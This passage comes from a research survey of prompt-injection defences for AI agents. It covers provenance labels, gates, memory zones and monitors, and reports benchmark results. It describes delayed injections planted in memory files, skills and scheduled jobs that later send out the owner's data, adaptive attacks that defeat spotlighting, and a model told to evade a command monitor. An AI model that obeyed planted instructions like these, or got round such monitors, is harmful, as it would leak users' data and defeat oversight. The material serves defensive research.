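Li and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrase, translation and splitting a value into pieces all defeat PACE's matching of protected data. Rewording wouldn't help an attacker who wanted the message to go to a stranger, though, because the authority check would refuse the recipient whatever the text said. A message cancelling the lesson is harder to stop because the owner did ask for a message to the teacher. Li and colleagues also tried an attack that adapted its wording over up to 50 attempts per case. It failed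 in all 30 cases, but every case had a goal outside the user's authority, so the test didn't cover messages like the cancellation.

In Agent-Sentry, the text comparison looks for exact copies and would find none. If the classifier's result were inconclusive, the next step would check the recipient but not the message body, since message bodies are nearly always new. An address from a trusted contact list would pass, and the message would never reach the judge.

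### When the model reports its own sources

Sequeira and colleagues assume that hostile text may take control of the model during a run. An attacker who managed that would also control the model's reports of its sources, which help determine whether the next action is allowed. The model could also misreport its sources by mistake.

Agent-Sentry therefore checks the model's reports against the text of the run. If the model takes an account number from an email but reports that it copied the number from the owner's request, the software can see that the number is in the email and not in the request. It treats a source it can't identify as unknown instead of trusted. These checks work well for account numbers, addresses and anything else the model copies exactly. The system relies most on the model's reports when the software has little evidence of its own. For example, the model might report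 that it derived a sentence from the owner's request when it really derived it from the email. The checks can't do much about this because neither text contains the sentence. There is also no argument to check when an email only persuaded the agent to act.

Sequeira and colleagues found that detection rates barely changed across three wordings of the attacks, ranging from 90.8% to 92.3%. None of the wordings appears to have been designed to make the model misreport its sources, so the result doesn't show how well the system would handle an attacker who knew about the reports. Replaying recorded runs, as they did, can't show this either, because the model wrote its reports before the replay.

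Protecting the log wouldn't solve the problem, because a false report remains false even if nobody can alter it. Wang and colleagues distinguish how a provenance record was produced from how well it is protected against later changes. Sequeira and colleagues suggest training models to report their sources better, or giving the job to a separate model. A separate model would at least not be the one choosing the actions, but it would still have to read the hostile text.

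Self-reports could be safer if software used them only to make labels more restrictive. Software could tighten the label when a model says an argument came from an email, but ignore a claim that it came from the owner unless it matches the owner's own words. False reports could then cause unnecessary questions but couldn't remove a taint. However, there would be many more questions about text the model had legitimately written for itself, which is the problem that estimating influence was supposed to solve.

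## How can a scheduled job carry out an attack planted weeks earlier?

In a *delayed injection*, an agent saves something from a hostile text, and the saved copy shapes an action days or weeks later, when the attacker is no longer involved. Most of the attacks described so far take effect in the same run in which the agent reads the text. Maloyan and Namiot call the delayed route a sleeper channel and illustrate it with a fictional agent owner called Alice. On a Monday, a member of a Telegram group gets Alice's agent to install a "morning news" skill, a set of instructions that the agent can reuse. The skill works, but three weeks later, when Alice asks for a tax summary by email, the agent answers her and also forwards her last fifty messages to an address she has never seen. The group member hasn't contacted the agent since that Monday, so searching the messages from the day of the forwarding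 wouldn't reveal an attack.

### Hiding places and triggers

Untrusted text can also survive in a memory note, an ordinary file or a scheduled job. Text saved in a file may take effect without the agent ever opening the file again. In one of Maloyan and Namiot's sketches, the owner asks the agent to follow an online guide to setting up a command line, and the guide includes an extra line to add to a settings file. The computer then runs that line whenever the owner opens a terminal, without involving the agent.

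Planting text often works. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested automated attacks on OpenClaw with four models, using 30 cases for each hiding place. Depending on the model, 53% to 73% of attacks on the main memory file succeeded, as did 23% to 77% of those on skills. An attacker can also split the work into small steps that each look harmless on their own, as in the test attacks built for *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (2026). A detector that examines one step at a time may miss such an attack.

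Maloyan and Namiot distinguish three triggers that can bring the saved text back:

- *The owner*: an ordinary request leads the agent to retrieve the text.
- *The agent*: one of the agent's own recurring loops brings it up.
- *An external event*: a timer, a computer starting up or a change to a code repository runs the stored job or command.

An initiator label could correctly record any of these without revealing an attack, because the attacker acted at an earlier stage.

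External events that wake an agent can also add new text to its prompt. According to GitLab's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026), OpenClaw put the contents of some wake-up requests in the part of the prompt reserved for trusted system messages. The program sending the request had to authenticate itself, but an authenticated program may pass on text that an outsider wrote.

### The daily health check

Maloyan and Namiot's main case is the daily health check described earlier, in which the agent copies an address from an email into a memory note, and later into a job that the owner requests. The timer then runs the job each day, and the results go to the attacker.

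The owner did ask for the job, but saying so is misleading about the address, which the owner may never have seen. The agent is a confused deputy here, and it passes OpenClaw's owner-only check on the scheduling tool. A log could then accurately describe every run as a scheduled job that a person requested. Under the inheritance rule for schedules, the job would at least keep the email's untrusted label.

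In the April 2026 code that Maloyan and Namiot examined, OpenClaw could require approval before running shell commands, but this check was based on the command, not on where the data behind it came from. The check also didn't cover the scheduling tool. Not every installation is exposed, because the attack needs the scheduler and outbound network access, which the paper's baseline configuration lacks.

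Maloyan and Namiot tested whether an unnamed reasoning model would create the job. They gave it OpenClaw's security warning about outside content, the memory note wrapped in OpenClaw's markers for such content, and the owner's request. In 19 of 20 trials, the model produced a valid call that would have created the job with the attacker's address. In the other, it produced an empty result. A two-stage version of the test ended in the attacker's favour in 7 of 10 trials.

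This small test covered one model and one scenario. The paper reports no matching trials without the warning, so the warning may have helped a little or not at all. It clearly wasn't enough, understandably, because although the model had been warned to be suspicious of the note, the owner had just asked it to do what the note describes.

### Why a warning label doesn't stop a planted task

A larger study, *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It measured separately whether each attack was planted and whether it later fired. The researchers used Nanobot, a small open-source agent that stores memories and runs heartbeats much as OpenClaw does. They tried to add a task to the heartbeat checklist in 30 attacks and an instruction to memory in 36. After each attack, they ran five follow-up rounds, each with a fresh agent. In the heartbeat rounds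 the agent received only the standard wake-up prompt, and in the memory rounds it received an ordinary request on a related topic.

The table gives the number of attacks that planted something, and the number that fired in the first and fifth rounds.

| Model | Heartbeat (of 30): planted / round 1 / round 5 | Memory (of 36): planted / round 1 / round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 / 3 |
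| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 / 3 / 3 | 8 / 6 / 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 / 17 / 15 | 17 / 11 / 13 |
| GLM-5 | 12 / 11 / 10 | 9 / 4 / 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 / 23 / 21 | 24 / 16 / 15 |

The models differ greatly in how easily an attacker can plant a task, but once a heartbeat task is planted, it usually runs and keeps running. Xu and colleagues found no measurable decay, although the number of heartbeat attacks that ran fell by no more than two for each of three models. Time alone offers little protection because the file stays the same and each fresh agent reads it as if for the first time.

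Some of this is probably due to Nanobot's own instructions, which require the model to carry out heartbeat tasks "exactly as specified without asking for additional confirmation" and to apply saved preferences without confirmation. Fewer planted tasks might run in a product with more cautious instructions. The memory figures are also closer to a worst case, because every follow-up request was on a topic that would bring the planted instruction back.

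GPT-5.4's low counts aren't very reassuring either. *AutoRedClaw* attacked the same memory file in Nanobot, also with GPT-5.4, and planted text in 56.7% of its cases, against about 8% here. The two studies used different attacks, and a model that resists one set can evidently be vulnerable to another.

Xu and colleagues then tried three text-based defences on three of the models. One wrapped the memory and heartbeat files in a marker labelling them untrusted. This cut the number of attacks that planted something from 11 of 66 to 2 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 52 to 37 with Qwen3. But it hardly affected tasks already in the files. Planted tasks fired noticeably less often in only one of six combinations of model and storage location, and a rerun without the marker showed a similar dip.

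Another defence told the agents they could inspect both files and delete anything suspicious, but they deleted no entries. The third, a set of general principles about treating stored text with caution, stopped every attack on Claude but raised the success rate of memory attacks on Qwen3 from 52.8% to 72.2%.

A label marking content as untrusted is a weak control when a stored task runs if the model only reads it. The model has to weigh the label against an instruction in its own files, and a heartbeat exists to carry out such instructions. Xu and colleagues suggest controls that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as restricting where the agent can send data or holding back writes that will persist after the session.

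### A gate outside the model

Maloyan and Namiot's defence moves the decision into ordinary software, which they call a gate. The gate relies on their source tags, which record the channel, person and device behind each item. The software that receives an item sets its tag from the authenticated source, and the model cannot edit it. The owner chooses which combinations of person and device to trust, rather than trusting a whole channel, because anyone might be able to write to it.

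Items derived from others follow the union rule. If S(x) is the set of sources behind item x, then for anything made from items b₁ to bₙ,

S(result) = S(b₁) ∪ S(b₂) ∪ … ∪ S(bₙ).

The memory note therefore keeps the email's source, and so does the job that uses the note. The text of the model's own tool calls also takes on the sources of everything the model has read since the session began, except items replaced by a summary that keeps their sources. An attacker can't remove a source by having the model reword the text, which the paper calls paraphrase laundering. This strict rule assumes that everything the model read influenced the call, so the gate also has the problem of over-tainting.

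The gate checks a closed list of consequential actions, which includes:

- sending messages or other data over the network
- writing files outside a scratch area
- creating, changing, loading or running skills and other add-ons
- creating, changing or removing scheduled jobs
- changing the agent's own instructions or configuration
- running shell commands, except for a documented set
- reading the contact list, which also has a default limit of ten reads in 24 hours

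The software refuses any operation that changes stored state and isn't on the list, so a new tool can't bypass the gate if someone forgets to classify it.

For an action *a* on the list, the software gathers S(a), the sources of everything that might have influenced it. If T is the set of sources the owner trusts, the gate allows the action when every input has a known source and

S(a) ⊆ T, or the owner has approved exactly *a*.

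If the software can't list all the inputs to an action, it refuses the action. In the health-check case, S(a) contains both the owner and the email's sender. The sender isn't in T, so the owner's request alone isn't enough for the software to allow the job.

### An approval for one exact action

The owner may really want a health check that reports to an outside service, so the gate has to allow exceptions. But an approval like "yes, set up the health check" is too broad, because it would cover any address. Maloyan and Namiot tie the approval to a *hash*, a short code calculated from a longer piece of data. Changing even one character of the data produces a different code, and finding two sets of data with the same code is practically impossible.

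The hash covers the kind of action, the items that influenced it, all its arguments, its target and the owner's device. Before hashing, the software puts the action into its final form, filling in defaults and resolving aliases, so that the hash describes what will run. The approval contains this hash, the approver's identity, an expiry time and a random number that works only once. The software marks the number as used when the action runs, so if the agent tries the same call again a minute later, the owner has to approve it again.

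The approval comes from a separate companion device over a channel that the model can't write to. Otherwise a model under an attacker's influence might produce a convincing approval itself.

A one-time approval is awkward for scheduled work because permission to create the daily job covers only its creation. Each run then sends data over the network, which is another action on the closed list. The paper says explicitly that approval to load a skill doesn't authorise what the skill does later. If software treated scheduled jobs the same way, the owner would have to approve the health check's report every morning. OpenClaw's "Always allow" button avoids the daily question, but the approval is then no longer tied to one particular action. An owner could instead check whom the address belongs to and endorse the address.

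### What the theorem guarantees

Maloyan and Namiot prove that every action the gate lets through either has only trusted sources or has a valid, unexpired, unused approval for that exact action from someone the owner trusts. The proof rests on seven assumptions about the surrounding software, and meeting them would be most of the work of making a real agent safe.

| Assumption | Evidence in the paper |
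|---|---|
| Every read or write of a tracked item passes one of ten checkpoints | Tests of five checkpoints around the scheduling tool |
| The receiving software sets source tags, and the model can't edit them | A check that the relevant lines exist in OpenClaw's code |
| The software can list everything that may have influenced an action, or else refuses it | Tests of the same five checkpoints |
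| Approvals arrive only through a channel that the model can't write to | None; the paper assumes it |
| The software can verify who issued an approval | None; the paper assumes it |
| A permanent record prevents anyone from reusing an approval | A test of the gate's code, but not of a working installation |
| The hash is secure, and the same action always produces the same hash | None; the paper relies on a standard hash function |

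The accompanying software passes 42 tests, of which 23 exercise the gate's decisions. Another 13 only confirm that particular lines of OpenClaw's code are where the paper locates them. Three replay the typical outcome of the probe and confirm that the gate blocks it, and the last three connect the five checkpoints to stand-ins for OpenClaw's scheduling code. Nobody has run the gate in a working OpenClaw installation. The untested checkpoints include those for shell commands, file writes and outgoing messages, which an attacker would most want to get around. A skill that calls the operating system directly would bypass every checkpoint, so the design also needs a sandbox to limit what skills can do.

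Even if all seven assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the owner reads the approval request carefully. The companion device should show the full details of the action, but the owner may still approve a long web address that looks plausible. The theorem also doesn't show how many useful tasks an agent could finish with the gate switched on.

Maloyan and Namiot have planned a fuller study of the gate. They intend to wait 50 harmless turns between planting an attack and triggering it, run at least 200 trials per condition, include attackers who know about the gate, and measure the gate's effect on 50 harmless tasks. The results don't seem to be out. The journal version of their paper still defers the evaluation, and in October 2026 Xu and colleagues described it as preregistered. For now, the evidence for the gate is a proof and a partial prototype, with no measured attack success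 rate.

### Posts that the owner never saw

A message can influence an agent days after the agent reads it, even if it contains no hidden instruction. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that checks email in the background and reads a message, apparently from a colleague, recommending a certain version of some software. The owner never opens the message. Days later, the agent installs that version because the recommendation is now in its memory.

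OpenClaw's heartbeats ran in the same session as the owner's conversations, so whatever the agent read in the background stayed in its context. The owner saw none of it in the chat window unless the agent raised an alert. Zhang and colleagues built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and planted false posts there. Some recommended software versions with known security flaws, others promoted risky financial products, and the rest cited papers that don't exist. Five OpenClaw agents with different personalities, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, read the posts during heartbeats. The researchers then gave them related tasks.

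In the first of three studies, the task came straight after the heartbeat, in the same session. When a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it, the post misled the agent with the "bold" personality 61% of the time and the one with the "skeptical" personality 17% of the time. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the moderator's status, and anyone can fake that agreement by commenting from several accounts.

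The other two studies tested whether the false claim would survive into a new session. In one, the agent had been sent to read the false post, and in the other it had browsed a feed where one post in 20 was false. After the heartbeat and some unrelated work, the owner asked the agent, with varying firmness, to save what it had learned. The table shows how often the agent saved the claim and how often the claim misled it in a new session without web search.

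| Owner's request | One post: saved / misled | One in 20: saved / misled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Jot down anything interesting | 26.7% / 17.8% | 8.9% / 4.4% |
| Save what you've learned | 40.0% / 24.4% | 17.8% / 11.1% |
| Save everything important | 64.4% / 42.2% | 13.3% / 6.7% |
| Review the session and save useful findings | 91.1% / 75.6% | 28.9% / 17.8% |

The right-hand column, where the rates are much lower, is the better guide to ordinary use. Web search reduced the highest rate in that column further, to 11.1%. The agents also saved nothing until the owner asked. But an owner who asks an agent to save the day's findings is probably thinking of the conversation on the screen. The owner makes the request, as in the health-check case, and it covers material the owner doesn't know exists.

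Zhang and colleagues tested a January 2026 version of OpenClaw with a small model. The same model judged whether each answer was misleading, though the researchers checked a sample by hand. OpenClaw's developers later proposed deleting heartbeats from the session's history when they found nothing to report, which would block part of this route. A later rule keeps material from heartbeat sessions out of automatic memory selection, but it wouldn't necessarily block the rest, because here the agent wrote to its memory at the owner's request.

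Once the agent has written "version 4 is ready for production" in its own notes, there is no sign in the sentence that the claim came from a stranger's post, so a label would have to record that. Even with the right label, a gate on consequential actions would help only if the agent itself acted on the claim, and might not protect an owner who took the agent's advice.

### Remembering a claim without acting on it

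A ban on saving anything that outsiders wrote would also stop agents from remembering a client's new address or a project's code name. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) let the agent save such claims but don't let them guide its actions. To show how much influence a memory has by default, they first saved a harmless writing habit in an agent's memory, which was to add a short section on risks and assumptions to reports. The agent did this in 14 of 30 tasks, although no user had asked for it.

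ZoneClaw divides memory into three zones. The policy zone holds the owner's rules, and no agent can change it. The trusted zone holds facts and procedures that may guide actions. The untrusted zone holds claims from outside, together with their sources. Four copies of the model with different permissions share the work:

- The *planner* divides up the owner's request, using only the policy and trusted zones.
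- The *observer* reads outside material and records claims in the untrusted zone, but takes no outward action.
- The *gatekeeper* compares those claims with the policy and trusted zones, and is the only one that can promote a claim to the trusted zone.
- The *executor* carries out the task and doesn't see the untrusted zone.

Ma and colleagues tested four attacks in which a planted claim could make the agent secretly copy emails to an outsider, repost updates in an extra chat channel, consult a fake documentation site or recommend the wrong shop. In each trial, the agent came across the claim during a legitimate task, and the user later made an ordinary request in a new session. The first task was a chat message in the user-triggered setting, while in the scheduled setting the researchers put it in the heartbeat file and woke the agent.

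With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and no defence, attacks succeeded in 50 of 60 user-triggered trials and 47 of 60 scheduled ones. With ZoneClaw, no attack succeeded in either setting, and the agent completed the user's later task in 57 of 60 trials in each. Across four models, ZoneClaw cut successful attacks from 372 of 480 to 6.

The attack was therefore about as dangerous whether a heartbeat or a user prompted the agent to read the hostile email that planted it. The trials don't show whether the same is true of jobs that *carry out* an attack on a timer, because a user's request started the harmful run in every trial. The heartbeat tests by Xu and colleagues come closer to testing this, but they didn't include ZoneClaw.

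When the researchers made the gatekeeper judge claims without access to trusted memory, it promoted the attacker's claim in 46 of 60 trials, up from none. The executor still refused to act on most of the promoted claims, and only 5 attacks succeeded. When they removed the gatekeeper and copied every claim into the trusted zone, 34 of 60 attacks succeeded. Two attacks designed with knowledge of how ZoneClaw worked, including one that planted fake evidence of approval, failed in all 30 trials.

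These results are better than any text-based warning has achieved, but they come without a guarantee like Maloyan and Namiot's. The gatekeeper is a language model that reads the attacker's words, and the prototype separates the four roles through their prompts, tool permissions and software hooks instead of the operating system's access controls. The gatekeeper in effect endorses outside claims automatically. In a separate test with harmless emails, it promoted a travel code, a project name and an engineering marker in all 30 trials. A new payee's account number would look much like those. The gatekeeper might detect the conflict if the owner's trusted memory already contained the piano teacher's old number, but for a payee the owner had never paid, it would have nothing to compare the number with.

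## How well do label-based defences withstand prompt injection?

Unlike ZoneClaw's gatekeeper, a label check in ordinary software doesn't read an email before deciding, so the email's wording makes no difference. This makes a guarantee possible. If a policy forbids an action whenever untrusted data contributed to it, no untrusted text can trigger that action, provided that:

- every piece of data gets the correct label when it enters the agent
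- anything derived from that data keeps the label
- every action goes through the check
- the policy forbids the right actions.

The guarantee covers only forbidden actions. An attacker may still be able to stop the household assistant from paying the piano teacher, or influence anything the policy allows. The guarantee also no longer holds if any one of the four conditions fails.

### Labels that only the model reads

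A defence called spotlighting puts markers around outside text so that the model will treat it with care. The markers are labels of a kind, but no software checks them before the agent acts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested spotlighting and eleven other defences that instruct the model, train it or filter for it. They used *adaptive attacks*, which are tailored to each defence.

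Spotlighting kept the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks as low as 1%, but the rate rose above 95% when a program kept rewriting its attacks in response to the results. Most of the twelve defences tested failed more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Participants in a competition of over 500 people found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting.

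Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, however much computation it took. Many real attackers would make less effort. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that an "untrusted" marker hardly affected tasks already planted in an agent's files.

### Checks outside the model

The reputations of systems such as CaMeL and FIDES also rest mostly on tests against fixed attacks. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn that such tests had made the weaker defences look strong. They ran an adaptive attack on Progent, which blocks tool calls that break written rules about tools and their arguments. Progent doesn't track where data came from, so the test is evidence about enforcement outside the model, not about labels.

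Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adaptive attack, which targeted the language model that updates Progent's rules, did no better, at 2.6%. But the researchers used one small model, eight tasks from each of three environments and a single handwritten attack template. In one environment, no attack worked even without a defence. The disguise meant to fool Progent may also have made the agent less likely to obey the attacker. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

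*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared more defences. Its attacker, a language model, rewrites an injection six times, given only the success rate of each version. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, rewriting raised the success rate from zero to 28.0% against PIGuard, a filter that scans for injected instructions. The rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT, which enforces a plan but also has a model judge outside instructions.

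CaMeL gave the best protection overall. Both CaMeL and ROPE, another system that tracks where data came from, are immune to reworded attacks as long as their policies are right. That condition matters, because attack rates against CaMeL were much higher in the PACE tests described earlier. CaMeL reduced useful work the most on four of the five models, while ROPE reduced it by at most 7 percentage points.

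Checks outside the model have therefore held up better so far, but in an easier test. The two groups of defences haven't faced the same attacker, and six rewrites are far fewer than the attempts Nasr and colleagues allowed.

### A harness with a proof

The second condition, that derived data keeps its label, is easy to get wrong in code. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found several places where CaMeL fails to preserve labels. Inserting an untrusted value into longer text could make CaMeL treat it as trusted. CaMeL also misses the leak in Fenton's old example, where a program reveals a secret by skipping a step.

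Another leak comes from CaMeL's retries. When an attempt fails, ordinary code outside the label tracking starts another. Whether a check blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attacker who could cause repeated attempts might learn the secret one yes-or-no answer at a time.

Garby and colleagues responded with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label that every step passes on. They wrote it in Lean, a language that can check mathematical proofs, and proved a form of non-interference for every program in LLMbda, including those a model writes during a run.

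Because models answer at random, the theorem compares probabilities. Take two runs that differ only in their untrusted text, and let μ₀(r) and μ₁(r) be the probabilities that each produces a trusted result *r*. The theorem guarantees a single set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, such that

μ₀(r) ≤ ω(r) and μ₁(r) ≤ ω(r) for every *r*.

If both runs always finish with a trusted result, μ₀ and μ₁ each add up to 1, so both must equal ω. Changing the untrusted text then doesn't affect the trusted results. If a run can get stuck, its probabilities add up to less than 1, and the theorem doesn't rule out the text affecting whether the run finishes.

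The theorem has an exception for endorsement, but a second theorem shows that endorsing data still can't leak secrets.

### Two failures in 1,296 runs

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda. A model writes a program for the user's task and tests it in a simulated world until it works, before the program runs on the real data. The model therefore never has to repair its program using error messages that an attacker may have influenced. The model may also write endorsements into the program, but it has to choose them before the program reads anything from outside.

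Attacks succeeded against Randori in two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. The runs tested each task with nine attacks and three models, repeating each combination three times. Both successes involved the same task and attack, with GPT-5.2 as the model. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The program had endorsed the file, so the payment passed the check. Without endorsement, the check blocks both the attack and the honest version of the task.

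Labels can't resolve this case, because the user let the file determine the payment and the label records only that the file came from outside. The CaMeL paper discusses the same case and excludes it from its threat model.

Ma and colleagues found that open-ended requests like these are generally the most dangerous. With GPT-4o mini and no defence, attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two more specific kinds of request. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of request. Progent and DRIFT often did so by allowing only tools that read data, which presumably also stops an agent from working through a legitimate to-do list.

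The table shows the share of banking tasks that Randori and CaMeL completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsement | Not reported | 54.2% |
| CaMeL, checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Randori with its checks on did about as well as CaMeL with its checks off. But with only 16 tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more. Randori also implements only some of CaMeL's policies.

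The security figures are even less informative about the checks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a step that a program written for the user's task would never contain, so writing the program first was usually enough to stop it. Even with CaMeL's checks off, only one attack succeeded in 240 completed runs with GPT-5.2. The main argument for LLMbda's checks is therefore the proof.

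### From commands to labels

LLMbda's theorem assumes that the tools and data sources are part of the program. But a coding agent can run any command on a computer, and a short script may open files or contact websites in ways that aren't obvious from the command. This makes it much harder to meet the third condition, that every action goes through the check.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by running each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holding back its network requests. It monitors what the command does, translates this into simple actions such as "copy" and "upload", and checks them against a policy. It then applies or discards the changes.

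In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and tries to upload the report again. The two upload commands are identical. Tether allows the first and blocks the second because the report now carries the inventory's label.

Tether's policies are also written in Lean, so people can prove properties of them. Sistla and colleagues proved that seven properties of the 24-rule test policy hold for any sequence of allowed actions. One is that an agent can't gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data. A language model wrote the proofs, but Lean checked them, so a mistake by the model couldn't produce a false theorem.

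The proofs take the simple actions as given, so they don't cover the translation of what the computer did into those actions. The researchers tested that translation with random combinations of file operations and with a model instructed to get past the monitor. The model's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they fixed the gaps it exposed.

Tether was tested on recordings of coding agents, some of which had been given a harmful side task, so the attacks came from the agents themselves and not from injected text. Tether's checks work the same way in both cases. It was compared with Anthropic's auto mode, in which a model reviews commands.

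| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs wrongly blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

These figures cover only runs in which Tether could follow every action, so they exclude runs that used background processes or databases. Sistla and colleagues refined the policy using recordings from the same benchmarks, so the policy may do worse on unfamiliar work. About a quarter of Tether's false alarms came from broad searches that opened secret files along with everything else.

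Some attacks break no rule about where data may go, such as adding a harmful change to a file that the agent is allowed to edit. The researchers count 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other as needing a reviewer who understands the content. They suggest adding a model to review those runs, but the guarantee would then depend on that model being right.

### False answers

Suppose the owner asks how much the piano teacher is owed, and a hostile email leads the assistant to answer £180 instead of £120. The assistant has taken no forbidden action. If the owner then types "pay her £180", the amount counts as trusted because the owner typed it.

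Narisetty and colleagues point out that CaMeL's designers explicitly do not aim to defend against misleading text. The best available response is probably to label answers as well as actions, so that the owner can see on screen that the £180 came from an outsider's email and know what to check.

### Poisoned tools and misplaced trust

Labels also fail if the software trusts the wrong source. A tool's description tells the model how to use the tool, but whoever runs the tool's server can add other instructions to the model. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) therefore ranks tool descriptions as the least trusted of five kinds of input, below raw web pages. Its system, the Agentic Reference Monitor, also records a hash of each tool's input format on first use and refuses later calls if the format has changed. This catches some tools that become malicious after installation, but not tools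 that were malicious from the start.

Reviewing a tool before installing it doesn't always remove the need for later checks. Li and colleagues, who built PACE, imagine two email skills with identical code but different written instructions. One skill's instructions tell the model to fill in a fixed template, while the other's tell it to include a password. They prove that if a reviewer's evidence looks the same for a safe skill and a leaking one, a reliable reviewer can't exempt either from later checks. PACE therefore checks the actual recipient and message against the user's request once they are known.

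According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if somebody forgets to label it. If it treated unlabelled data as untrusted, the same mistake would lead to an unnecessary question instead of a security hole.

### Bad values in permitted arguments

If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, the file's identifier has to come from a search result. The same result might contain a request to send a copy to someone else. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* separates the two according to whether the outside data fills in a detail of something the user authorised or adds something new.

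Its system, SARA, also stops a value from gaining authority through repetition. If an attacker's address first appears in an email and later in the results of a legitimate search, SARA still treats it as the attacker's suggestion. Attacks succeeded in at most 0.63% of cases across the main tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. But SARA relies on a model to judge what the user authorised, and it leaves out cases where the user tells the agent to do whatever a document asks. SARA wouldn't resolve Randori's two failures.

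### What an agent learns from a refusal

An agent can learn something from a request even when the software blocks it. In Chinaei's example, an injected instruction gets the agent to request a protected file. The software refuses, but the wording of the refusal reveals that the file exists, and the agent then emails that fact to the attacker. The email contains nothing from the file, so an ordinary label check would not stop it. An attacker could find out which files a system contains by repeating this with many files.

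The Agentic Reference Monitor adds each refusal to its record of where information came from and links it to the agent's next call. It then blocks that call because the refusal may have influenced it. This stopped the attack in the example, one of only three scenarios in the evaluation.

The rule would also block harmless calls that follow a refusal, as Chinaei acknowledges. In the published algorithm, the second refusal seems to count against the next call as well, so one blocked request could block the rest of the session. A simpler precaution would be to give the agent the same answer whether or not a protected file exists. That would hide the file's existence, but it wouldn't help when the refusal itself depends on a secret, as in CaMeL's retries.

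### Does AgentDojo still tell defences apart?

AgentDojo's fixed attacks are a weak test of security with recent models, as the tests of CaMeL on GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 showed. Ma and colleagues found the same for Claude Haiku 4.5, against which the attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time even without a defence. Adaptive attacks make the benchmark more informative, at least for weaker models.

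AgentDojo's tasks also favour agents that plan everything in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only 6 of its 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan along the way. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark do, and all include helpful instructions from outside, such as a shop's request to log in before paying, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring every instruction it finds. The tasks average 7.1 steps, about twice as many as AgentDojo's.

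The table shows some of the results with GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL scored zero on both attack success and task completion with all four models in the main comparison. An agent that did nothing would get the same scores, so CaMeL's perfect security is no achievement here. The result reflects CaMeL's fixed plans more than its labels, since PACE, which checks each call as it is made, reduced task completion only a little on the same benchmark.

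AgentDyn separates defences well by how much work they let agents do, but its attacks are also fixed, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks are weak against the latest models. The benchmark also instructs agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, so it can't measure how much more a label-based agent could do if a person approved the few actions its labels had stopped.

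## What can provenance show about actions nobody asked for?

A person may also need to stop actions that pass every label check, such as the payment the household assistant started on its own, if the owner meant to pay the piano teacher in cash. Kolluri and colleagues use labels to reduce the number of approvals, but they write that information flow control can replace human approval "for security purposes but not in general", because it can't prevent a model from making something up or misreading its user.

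Catching these errors takes a different test from an integrity check, which passes an action unless it finds something untrusted. In this test, an action fails unless the checker finds something the user said or authorised that covers it. An *agent* label can show which actions need the test but can't show whether they pass, since "sort out this month's bills" may well cover a payment that the assistant chose by itself.

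### Three ways to misread a request

ProvenanceGuard, a checker that She, Liang and Kang (2026) present in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, applies this test before each tool call runs. "Misalignment" often refers to a model pursuing goals of its own. Here it means that an agent with no bad intent acts on a misunderstanding or an unjustified assumption. It comes in three types:

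- *Tool-level*: the user asks the agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent sends Daniel money instead.
- *Parameter-level*: the agent picks the right tool but fills in an amount or a recipient that nothing in the conversation supports.
- *Interpretation-level*: the user says to "handle" a payment request, and the agent pays it, although declining it would have fitted the instruction equally well.

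In the third type, every part of the action can have support and the action can still be wrong. She and colleagues therefore consider the alternatives too. An action is admissible if its tool suits some part of the user's task, its values can be derived from the request or from earlier results, and the tool with those values would do that part of the task. If A is the set of admissible actions at this step, the proposed action *x* passes only when

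A = {x}.

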